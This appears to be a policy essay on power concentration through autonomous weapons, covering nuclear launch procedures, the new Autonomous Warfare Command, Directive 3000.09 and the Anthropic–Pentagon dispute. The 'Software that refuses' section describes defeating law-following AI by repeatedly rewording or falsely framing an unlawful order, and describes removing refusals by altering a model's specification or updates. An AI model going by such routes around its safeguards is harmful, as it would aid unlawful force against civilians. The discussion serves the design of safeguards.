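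Arendt didn't expect people to refuse reliably either. She thought that the desire to obey a strong leader was at least as common as the desire to command, and that Gandhi's nonviolent campaign would have ended in "massacre and submission" against Stalin or Hitler. She claimed that rulers need support, but some rulers have had plenty of support for atrocities.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whom Ferguson (2025) cites, believes autonomous machines could act more ethically in battle than human soldiers. Engineers could in principle build one that refuses to fire on a crowd, but whoever controls its software could remove that rule from every copy at once. Forethought also expects officers to be reluctant to let a machine reject an order they insist is legal. Arkin's argument is strongest where the commander wants to obey the law and the soldiers might not, but such machines would give little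 protection against a commander who wants a massacre.

Drones still need people to build, charge, arm and repair them. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), an essay by Roger Berkowitz, accepts this but argues that a programmer or electrician can justify such work far more easily than a soldier can justify killing dissenters. Another of Milgram's experiments supports his argument. When volunteers did a secondary task while someone else gave the shocks, 37 of 40 continued to the end.

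Timing makes support crews an even weaker check. A technician who arms a drone in the morning may not know where it will fly that night. If the drones are already charged and armed when the order comes, the crew can't stop the first attack by refusing to work, though it could stop later attacks or prevent the drones from patrolling a city for a month. Support crews therefore count among the people needed to hold a country, but because a coup may be over in a night, they perhaps shouldn't count among those needed to seize it.

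Syria shows how much the longer period can matter. In 2013 Berkowitz cited Bashar al-Assad as a ruler who had survived through unlimited violence, though this had greatly weakened his power. When rebels began an offensive in late 2024, much of Assad's army stopped fighting, and he fell in less than two weeks. A drone force wouldn't have stopped fighting because of exhaustion or low pay, but the mechanics who maintained it might have deserted for those reasons.

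**Central control can restrain rogue units.** If local crews can fire without headquarters, a mutinous colonel can too. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, rebel pilots bombed the parliament in Ankara. If the elected government had been able to ground those aircraft remotely, it would have saved lives. A leader with dependable control of the armed forces also has less reason to fear his own generals.

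This argument is good where the main danger comes from below. But the Turkish rebels also captured the chief of the general staff, and they still failed, partly because most of the armed forces didn't follow them. If headquarters had controlled an obedient drone force, taking headquarters might have been enough. Central control protects a government from rebels who don't hold the centre, but it also makes the centre much more valuable to seize. It doesn't protect citizens from an elected leader who refuses to leave office.

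Rivals may not require a human crew for every drone, and a country that does could lose to them. Amodei himself supports arming democracies with AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies that have it.

That is a much stronger reason to have many drones and few operators per drone than to let one person command all of them. A country with 10,000 drones and 100 operators could put the operators under 20 independent commanders or under one, and the enemy would face the same number of drones. A single commander can coordinate faster, which might matter in defending against a large missile attack. But an enemy who kills that commander or breaks into one headquarters could disable or capture the whole force.

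A military balance between countries also does not protect people from their own governments. Amodei warns that several AI-armed powers could hold one another in check while each represses its own population.

### One command or one trigger?

The United States is now moving its drone programmes under fewer leaders. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services in one region or for one kind of task. Unified administration is different from centralised authority to fire, although the planned command could look like the concentration that Amodei fears.

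Most of what the Pentagon has published about its new Autonomous Warfare Command concerns administration. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would have "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots, and that Hegseth wants to combine buying equipment with using it. He also wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units, which would spread some authority outwards. Special Operations Command is probably the nearest precedent. It buys some of its own equipment and prepares its own forces, but regional commanders usually direct their missions. If the new command works the same way, the admiral in charge of U.S. forces in the Pacific would still direct drone strikes there.

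The command's approved mission can be read more broadly. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) quotes a memo of 30 November that combines building unmanned systems with a promise to "deliver persistent combat power". That could mean that the command would supply drones to other commanders or use them in combat itself. Vincent reports nothing from the memo about who would authorise a strike.

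Another headquarters with a similar name does plan to use such weapons itself. MeriTalk reports that US Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean, announced its own autonomous warfare command in April 2026, dedicated to "employing" autonomous and unmanned systems. The new command's authority is regional, so an assessor shouldn't treat its plans as evidence about the national headquarters.

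The president and the defense secretary already have authority over every combatant command, so creating another doesn't change who can give the highest orders. It would change how many people are needed to carry them out, which matters more. A president who wanted to misuse the military's drones would need hundreds or thousands of people if the drones from every service still had their own crews and local commanders, but might need only a dozen if one headquarters could direct them all from a few screens.

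Shared software could reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed, even if the chain of command stays the same. In June 2026 Hegseth created an office to oversee how the services develop, buy and field most of their drones, along with the AI and swarming software that guides them. The largest programmes, including the Air Force's drone wingmen, stay with the services (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). Common software can make drones cheaper and easier to repair, but Forethought warns that if it is widely shared, one attacker could compromise most of a fleet through a few weaknesses.

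Suppose 500 units each have 20 drones, a commander and separate controls. Using all 10,000 drones seems to require at least 500 people to cooperate, but only three are needed if three engineers can send every drone an update that changes whose orders it accepts. All 500 commanders could then refuse without stopping the drones, unless their crews could still switch them off by hand.

The Pentagon hasn't settled most of this. It plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up money depends on a bill that may not pass. A new combatant command also needs legislation, which would give Congress a chance to decide who may direct the drones and who may change their software. But according to the memo,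 if Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

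## Dividing the authority to use force

The United States has spent eighty years working out who may use its nuclear weapons. No officer can launch one alone, but the president can order the launch of all of them without anyone's agreement.

### Many hands, one order

Under the two-person rule, nobody should be able to arm a nuclear weapon alone. Engineers built this rule into the weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that came into use in the early 1960s. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a version in which the weapon can't arm until people enter two different codes at nearly the same moment. A government document on the website The President and the Bomb lists simpler models with one four-digit code. With either kind, the crew guarding a bomb can't use it on their own because someone else holds the code.

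On a Columbia University web page, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin lists the people these locks should stop: terrorists with a stolen bomb, "insane American military officers", and allies with their own plans. The list doesn't include the president. The unlock codes go out with a president's order, so the locks protect the president's control over the weapons without limiting it.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how a president's order to launch nuclear missiles is carried out. The president reads a code from a card to prove his identity to a command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon. Officers there turn the order into a message of about 150 characters, which they can send within a minute. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with a card from their own safe. On a submarine, four people must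 take part, and the missiles are ready after about 15 minutes. Land-based missiles can launch in two minutes, and nobody can recall them.

Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. When both officers in a crew turn their keys, the crew casts one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. Two crews, or four of the ten officers, are therefore enough. Four officers could also stop the launch by refusing, but only if each belonged to a different crew. If the six officers in three crews refused, the other two crews could still launch the missiles.

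The underground crews also don't know why the order came or whether the country is under attack, and they presume that an authentic order is lawful. A launch needs many people, but nearly all of them can check only whether the order is genuine, not whether it is right. Knight-Boyle concludes that only senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would know enough to recognise an unlawful order. They have a legal duty to refuse one, but General Robert Kehler, who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that an officer with doubts should ask the president for more information rather than say no. The Congressional Research Service also expects doubts about legality to lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

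### Should one person decide?

Giving the decision to one person was partly a way to restrain the military. The order to bomb Hiroshima went out with the approval of the secretary of war and the army chief of staff. Knight-Boyle thinks President Truman's exclusion from much of the planning helped persuade him to take control of later decisions, and official policy gave those decisions to the president in 1948. Later governments also took back authority delegated to commanders. Until 1992 the head of North American air defence was allowed to use small nuclear weapons under strict conditions if he couldn't reach civilian leaders. Some submarine crews could physically launch without an outside code until 1997.

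The other reason is speed. According to NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons*, fear of a sudden Soviet attack shaped the whole procedure. Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. Detecting them and sending orders would take up part of that time, so the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

Critics reply that a president can be erratic, ill or misinformed. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was so worried about Richard Nixon that he told officers to check with him or the secretary of state before obeying a launch order. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him about any such order. Neither man had the legal power to stop a launch order. *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump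 a 'nuclear escape'* (Slovic and McDermott, 2026) argues that the war in Iran has made the danger more urgent.

Three proposals would add people to the decision to strike first. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require approval from Congress. Representative Scott Peters would have the defense secretary certify to Congress that the order is valid and lawful. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the defense secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is lawful, except during an enemy attack.

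Knight-Boyle raises several objections. Officials might lose time arguing over whether an attack had begun. Limiting a commander in chief during a war may be unconstitutional, and letting unelected officials veto an elected president is undemocratic. The constitutional objection depends on the source of the president's power. The Congressional Research Service calls it inherent in the president's role, while Knight-Boyle traces it largely to policy and tradition, which would be easier to change.

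The need for speed is a good reason to let one person order retaliation, but a poor one for a first strike on a country that hasn't attacked, because a president considering one has time to involve someone else. Finding someone independent is harder. The president chooses the defense secretary and the attorney general and can dismiss either. In October 1973, Nixon wanted to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor that evening. Congress would be more independent, but getting a signature from it would be slower and harder to keep secret.

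William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina would leave the president in charge but allow more time to decide, by taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option to launch on warning of an attack. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being turned off. He also fears that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert. His first objection might not apply to the missiles that replace the present ones.

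Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, such as the one the American and Chinese presidents made in 2024, don't specify how many humans that requires.

### Two approvers for one target

A drone force might attack a thousand targets in a day, so requiring a second approval is a bigger burden than it is for a weapon that may never be used. If the second reviewer takes two minutes per target, a thousand strikes add about 33 hours of work a day, which five people could do in one shift each.

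Suppose each reviewer approves 10 percent of bad targets. Out of 1,000 bad targets, one reviewer lets through 100. If a second reviewer checks those 100 and makes errors independently of the first, 10 get through, or 1 percent of the original 1,000. But if the first reviewer approved the 100 because a database mislabelled them as barracks, and the second relies on the same database, the second approves all 100 and the error rate is still 10 percent. Most real cases are probably somewhere in between, because reviewers usually share some of their evidence.

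A second reviewer also makes the force less reliable. The table assumes that each reviewer is reachable 95 percent of the time.

| Rule | Chance that enough reviewers are reachable | Bad targets approved, independent errors | Bad targets approved, same false data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Two, who must both approve | 90% | 1% | 10% |
| Three, any two of whom can approve | 99% | Up to 2.8% | 10% |
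| Two, with a third who replaces an absent one | 99% | 1% | 10% |

The last rule is better than letting any two of three reviewers approve, because a commander can't use the third reviewer to get around a refusal. But if each reviewer also wrongly rejects 5 percent of good targets, two of them together reject almost 10 percent.

Separate reviewers also need separate evidence. In the American missile warning system, satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars, which rely on different physics, then search for the missile itself. A fault in an infrared sensor shouldn't produce a false radar track. For a drone strike, one reviewer might judge the live video while the other checks a recent satellite image and the records of nearby schools and clinics, without seeing the first reviewer's answer. Waiting for a second source takes time. The radars may not detect a missile until about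 ten minutes after launch, and a president could decide before then.

### Separate keys, rising rank and expiry dates

A force can save its slowest checks for the few decisions that affect many later attacks, such as activating a fleet or widening its list of permitted targets. Suppose an air commander can activate 200 drones against enemy radars, but only an official outside that command can add trucks to the list. A commander who wanted to use the drones against a convoy of protesters would then need that official's cooperation.

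The second official must also approve software changes that widen the set of targets. If the drones attack anything they identify as a radar with at least 95 percent confidence, lowering that threshold to 60 percent would let them attack more objects without any change to the order. The drawback is delay when the enemy adapts. If it moved its launchers onto ordinary trucks, for example, the drones would not attack them until the second official agreed. Either official should be able to narrow the target list alone, since wrongly removing a target is easier to reverse than wrongly adding one.

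Larger forces can also require approval from higher ranks. A captain might be allowed to send ten drones, a general a hundred, and the defense secretary a thousand. The rule has to count all the drones a person has active, or the captain could send a hundred in ten separate orders. This protects well against a rogue captain, but it gives the largest decisions to the people best placed to seize power. The number of approvers therefore has to rise with the size of the force too, and some should be people the leader can't dismiss.

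Forethought suggests two ways to divide the authority to use force. In the first, junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general could use a large force only through them. In the second, a large force could act as one group after several people approve its orders, with more approvals required for bigger changes in its aims. Using junior officers keeps many people in a position to refuse orders, which is why large crews restrain rulers. Having a few people approve orders for the whole force can coordinate the weapons better, but the group is small enough for a leader to fill with loyalists.

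Officials can stop an armed force by doing nothing if its authority expires unless renewed. Suppose a fleet's permission to attack lapses every six hours unless an official renews it, and each renewal has an independent 5 percent chance of being refused. Holding a city for a month would take about 120 renewals, and the chance of getting them all is 0.95^120, or about 0.2 percent. A coup that is over in twelve hours might need only two, which it would get 90 percent of the time. The 0.2 percent figure is too low if the same official, loyal to the plotters, renews every time, so the duty should rotate.

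The code on the president's nuclear card changes daily, which is a partial precedent for permission that expires, although the president's authority doesn't lapse. If the drones lost all permission to fire at expiry, an enemy could disarm the fleet by jamming the link for six hours or destroying the headquarters. Expiry could instead leave the drones free to shoot down incoming missiles but not to attack anything on the ground, which would make them little use for holding a city.

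### A lawyer's veto and an outsider's record

Lawyers help prepare the attack options that a US president carries, so most of the legal work comes before a crisis. If the president wants something else, planners can quickly build a small new option, which lawyers still review. But when the president gives the order, the people who must accept that it is lawful are officers with some training in the law of war.

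A drone force could adopt the prepared menu and give the lawyer a veto. Missions that a lawyer had already cleared, such as destroying air defences in a named area, could start at once. Missions against a new type of target or in a new place would have to wait for the lawyer's approval. The veto would be a weak check if the commander wrote the lawyer's performance review or could ask a different lawyer after a refusal. Forethought raises the possibility of a court that could veto unlawful orders. A court would be more independent, but probably too slow for anything except activating a large force or changing its purpose.

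The law also gives a wartime leader wide discretion. Weaver imagines an attack that kills 7 million Russian civilians but saves 170 million Americans, and says it would be proportionate if the president could show that it would have that effect. A lawyer with the power to block attacks might therefore allow one that most people would find horrifying.

Records can expose preparations for an attack, though they can't stop one. Forethought wants developers and governments to share logs of high-stakes AI use with several trusted outsiders and to publish redacted versions. For weapons, a useful log would include who activated the force, who widened its targets, who refused, and who replaced those who refused. If one official had quietly collected both keys, an inspector from the legislature could find that in the log. Copies should go to several bodies at once so that nobody can delete the only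 one. But an enemy who obtained the log could learn how the force fights. Delaying outsiders' access would reduce that risk, but the delay would have to be short enough for them to notice a plot in time.

### Software that refuses

All these measures depend on people, whom a leader can replace. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the refusal into the machine. A law-following AI is loyal to the person it works for but refuses to break the law for that person. The paper contrasts it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that helps its boss and seems likely to go unpunished. The paper focuses mainly on AI that does office work for governments, but it includes operating military drones among the jobs AI might do.

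O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the risk of prison now restrains officials from carrying out criminal orders. Software has no fear of prison, so replacing officials with it removes that restraint unless designers put something in its place. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability, so they don't want programmers to translate each law into code. They want developers to prove that a system follows the law before a government uses it in a sensitive role. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) stresses the parallel with employment, where a worker's own duty to obey the law stops an employer from profiting by ordering a crime.

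If it worked, it could greatly reduce the share of the force that attacks. In the earlier example of ten operators, 95 percent of the force attacks the crowd on average. If software recognised the order as unlawful nine times out of ten, and every drone ran the same software, the average would fall to 10 percent. Because the drones would all make the same decision, there would be a one in ten chance that the whole force attacks, and otherwise none of it would.

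But a plotter with a private copy of the software could try different wordings, or describe the protesters as armed invaders, until the software accepted the order. If each new wording had an independent 10 percent chance of working, 22 attempts would give a 90 percent chance that at least one worked. Nobody could rehearse a coup on soldiers this way without some of them reporting it. The software should therefore send a report outside the chain of command when it refuses such an order, as Forethought recommends, and no official should have a private copy.

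**Who decides what is unlawful?** The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If the software accepts them, a president can have a lawyer declare an unlawful attack legal, but if it rejects them, it can block an elected leader's orders. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the software should accept them. They consider having AI predict what a court would decide, but many military questions never reach a court. They also worry that a single judge could change the behaviour of every system at once, and suggest using a randomly chosen panel of judges. Forethought warns that if machines always deferred to a court, the court itself could seize power.

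*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws depend on ideas such as intent, which are hard to apply to AI. This matters in war because the crime of attacking civilians depends on what the attacker knew and meant to do.

A short list of forbidden acts would be easier to define than "unlawful". Forethought tentatively suggests that autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens, which would leave human soldiers to respond to any uprising. Some cases would be difficult, such as citizens fighting alongside an invader, but the rule would forbid firing on a square full of protesters without requiring the software to judge proportionality.

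Software that refuses unlawful orders may also refuse lawful ones in combat. If commanders give 10,000 orders, 10 of them unlawful, and the software refuses 9 of the unlawful orders and 1 percent of the lawful ones, it wrongly refuses about 100 orders. About eleven of every twelve refusals are then mistakes, and some of them may get soldiers killed. An enemy who knew the rules could cause more mistakes, for instance by painting hospital markings on an ammunition store. O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an AI will obey the law.

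**Does the commander lose command?** Commanders already give orders to people who have a legal duty to refuse unlawful ones. But an officer can argue with a soldier, and a soldier who wrongly refuses in wartime can face severe punishment. With software, officers would want a way to override a refusal. If the commander could do this alone, the refusal would be pointless, but requiring two other people to approve the override, including someone outside the command, would keep most of the protection. Getting their approval would take too long for a gun defending a ship, but such a gun has little need of a refusal rule.

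A few clear prohibitions on a force that could be used at home are therefore much easier to justify than a machine that judges the legality of every strike. For ordinary targeting, a human lawyer with separate evidence is easier to question than such a machine.

### Who controls the instructions

Developers train an AI system to follow a written description of how it should behave, often called a model specification. Anyone who can change the specification, or the software trained on it, can remove all of the system's refusals. Forethought therefore argues that no single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that several bodies should see the full specification of any military system. A supplier could add limits to its contract, but a government might reject them.

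The two-person rule suits software updates well because they are rare compared with strikes. Forethought recommends taking a digital fingerprint of an AI model after training and storing copies in several places, so that people can detect any later change. A weapon could also be built to load software only if two separate offices had signed its fingerprint. Both offices would need to test the update themselves, or they would be like the two reviewers who relied on one database. The delay could be harmful if an enemy found a way to blind the drones and the repair had to wait for a signature.

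Forethought also wants a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. If any one of five officials can use it, plotters need all five to leave it alone, but one traitor or hacker can disarm the country. Requiring any two of the five would stop a lone traitor, but plotters could then keep the weapons running with the cooperation of four officials instead of five. Dividing the fleet into parts with separate switches and different suppliers would also limit how much of it anyone could disable or capture at once.

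## Setting the rule within a country

A government can impose most of these safeguards on its own forces without waiting for any other country. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It is an internal policy rather than a law, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

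The central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the omission was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where a force uses the weapon.

The Department of Defense is more precise about testing. A weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. It has to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The screen must clearly show which actions the operator has to take and which the system takes by itself. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work as well as before. The directive asks designers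 to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" but gives no figure for what is acceptable.

An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research for the first approval and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. For the first approval, the officials look mostly at plans. For the second, they need test results, trained operators, a finished legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change substantially.

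Many weapons skip these reviews. The table applies the directive's definitions to some of the cases from earlier sections.

| System | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that fires only after an operator approves the target | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that fires after twenty seconds unless an operator cancels | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that hunts for launchers with no link to anyone | Autonomous | Yes |
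| Drone with both an approval mode and an automatic mode | Autonomous | Yes |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Software that ranks targets for an officer | Probably not a weapon system | No, the directive doesn't apply |

The ship's gun is exempt because it fires at objects to defend people on board against a sudden attack. A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed boats. These exemptions match the cases where a veto is easiest to justify.

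The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is easier to abuse, because it depends on how the military intends to use a weapon as well as on what the weapon can do. Just Security points out that forces treat some weapons as semi-autonomous by policy, even though the weapons could already operate autonomously. Commanders need the senior approvals before they use such a weapon autonomously or modify it for autonomous use. But if the only barrier is a software setting, an outsider cannot tell whether commanders have followed this rule.

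The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need", at the request of any of the reviewing officials. The waiver clause sets no time limit. The rule on human judgment still applies under a waiver, but the reviewing officials no longer check that the weapon complies with it.

### Neither a person in the loop nor a limit on numbers

The phrase "in the loop" doesn't appear in the directive. The senior reviews exist so that officials can permit autonomous weapons. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, Michael Horowitz, the official who led the rewrite, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

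Officials sometimes describe the directive differently. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who said in June 2026 that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". American forces may operate this way, but the directive doesn't require them to.

It is hard to find out what they do. Just Security reads the directive to mean that the US military doesn't currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but adds that the Pentagon has never said so directly. I don't think the text supports even that reading, since it sets out an approval process without recording which weapons have gone through it. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department couldn't comment on the review of any particular weapon.

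The directive also sets no limit on how many weapons one person may command. The officials have to verify seven things before development and seven before fielding, but none of the fourteen concerns the number of weapons per operator or attacks per hour. Reviewers could therefore disagree about whether someone with four seconds per target is exercising an appropriate level of judgment, and a lenient one could decide that the operator's training and a clear screen are enough.

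The directive also doesn't require anyone to count the people whose cooperation an attack needs. If a president wanted to clear a square with a hundred drones and one loyal officer approving every shot, the drones would be semi-autonomous, so the three officials would never review them. Even if they did, the president nominates all three, as well as the deputy secretary who can waive the review. The directive is a reasonable defence against badly designed weapons, but it wasn't written to restrain the country's leaders.

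### The order to revise it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval.

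The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the new policy could stay secret.

The memorandum gives only a few hints about what a revision would contain. It says that commanders remain accountable and that AI must be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A person with a veto would meet that definition, but so might someone who can only switch the weapon off after it has hit the wrong target.

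It also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. A framework issued with the memorandum had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That prohibition seems to have been cancelled too, although the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains a similar commitment.

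In April 2026 the Pentagon had already secretly changed another rule by approving a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, its guidance on how staff choose and process targets. Bloomberg revealed the change on 25 June. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) reports that the new text describes a move from today's "human in the loop" systems to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The text also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight.

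Wondrasek concludes that people will no longer always pull the trigger, which goes further than the quoted words. Amoussou (2026) reports in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* that AI could start "certain steps" of the process under a person's supervision. An action in that process might be sending a drone to take a second picture or firing a missile. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools don't select and strike targets on their own. Only the 2018 edition of the doctrine is public, so outsiders can't check which steps the new one covers.

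### How fast should the Pentagon go?

The administration argues that earlier governments slowed the military down with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals fielded AI with little concern for human oversight. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, makes the case in more detail. A typical small attack drone in Ukraine needs three to six people, so an army can't use huge numbers of them unless software takes over some of the work. Rescuing downed crews can also take a large force. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. Bondar and Mande mainly argue that Russia learns from every autonomous attack it makes, and they don't think the United States can match that by deliberating.

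They weaken the argument somewhat by claiming both that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. Their remedy is sensible whichever claim is right. They want American forces to experiment in their own training areas, where a mistake is much less likely to kill a civilian.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, fears that the rewrite will be careless. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to accidental attacks on American troops, allies and civilians. After such an accident, an ally might close its bases or airspace to American forces. An enemy who knew this could try to cause one, for example by feeding false signals to a weapon that the Pentagon had tested too quickly. Gallego asked whether the department had studied this risk,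 whether it briefs allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether its autonomous warfare group has any staff working on civilian harm. He asked for answers by 26 June but had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week.

Horowitz is less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Soldiers do have reason to want them, since their own drones could shoot them. But the same motive did not stop Patriot batteries from shooting down friendly jets in 2003, despite warning signs in earlier tests.

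A shorter test also proves less. Suppose testers want to be 95 percent confident that a drone mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one less than once in 1,000 encounters. They need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake, which takes 60 days at 50 a day. In ten days, 500 encounters without a mistake would show only that the rate is probably below one in 167. The testers might have to start again after a software update that changes how the drone recognises vehicles. Simulation can add thousands of encounters overnight, but it covers only situations that someone thought to include.

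So cutting back on reviews is a poor way to save time. The Pentagon could move faster by building more test ranges, or by fielding a weapon first for uses where mistakes do little harm, such as shooting down drones over the sea.

### What Congress has proposed

Congress could put some of this into law through the annual defence authorisation bill. The Senate's version for 2027 would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also bar the military from planning attacks with AI without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", and from tracking constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. NOTUS reports that the bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons.

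The House Armed Services Committee's version would go further by making the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". It could bring targeting software such as Maven under the directive.

Bondar and Mande want a similar extension, but they give two inconsistent descriptions of it. One covers any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude Maven whenever an officer has to approve the strike. The other covers anything "whose actions can lead to a kill", which would include Maven and perhaps a weather forecast. Congress would have to draw a line somewhere between them, and a workable rule might cover software that proposes or ranks particular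 targets.

Neither chamber's provisions had become law by early December. A Senate committee had approved its version by the summer, and Congress was still weighing additions to the defence bill on 3 December, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026).

If they pass, the Pentagon could no longer drop these rules by itself. But the Senate bill repeats the directive's vaguest phrase without defining it, so the Pentagon would still decide what counts as appropriate. The nuclear clause is clearer and would keep a person in the decision, though one person would still be enough.

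Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date within six months. That is a good reason not to write a fixed number of drones per operator into law. It isn't a reason to leave out numbers altogether, because Congress could require the Pentagon to report them for each system:

- What does the weapon do if the operator doesn't respond?
- How many attacks may one person approve in an hour?
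- What share of planted errors do its operators refuse?
- How few people could use the whole fleet, counting engineers who can change its software?

The Pentagon could classify the answers and still give them to the committees.

Wondrasek describes two other proposals. Craig Douglas Albert wants Congress to define meaningful human control in law and suspend a programme's funding if the military breaks the rule. Eli Talbert would instead change daily targeting work by requiring that different people find the target and authorise the attack, and by having the software hide its confidence score until the analyst has written down a first judgment. Talbert's rules would be easier for an inspector to check because each leaves a record.

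### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

A private company briefly imposed a stricter limit than the directive does. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic to bring its AI model Claude into military systems. Anthropic's terms excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic was willing to adapt other terms but refused to give up these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The research service adds that the Pentagon isn't publicly known to use Claude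 or any similar model in such weapons, so the dispute was mostly about future use.

The word "lawful" would exclude very little here. The directive allows autonomous weapons, and no American law requires a person to approve each attack. As for surveillance, Amodei pointed out that agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant.

The Pentagon responded in February and March with "unprecedented coercive actions", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The contract ended, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can cut a company off from military work. CBS News reported that Anthropic sued, alleging retaliation.

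In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

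The two rulings can both stand because they concern separate designations. The California court looked at why the government had punished the company, while the appeals court's majority looked at what the company could do to the software.

In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) see the central issue as who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits on AI in war. There is a good case for letting a supplier set some of them. Anthropic, for example, knows better than any general how often Claude makes mistakes. A supplier is also one more party whose refusal might stop a misuse of force, and because it is outside the chain of command, a president can't dismiss its chief executive for refusing.

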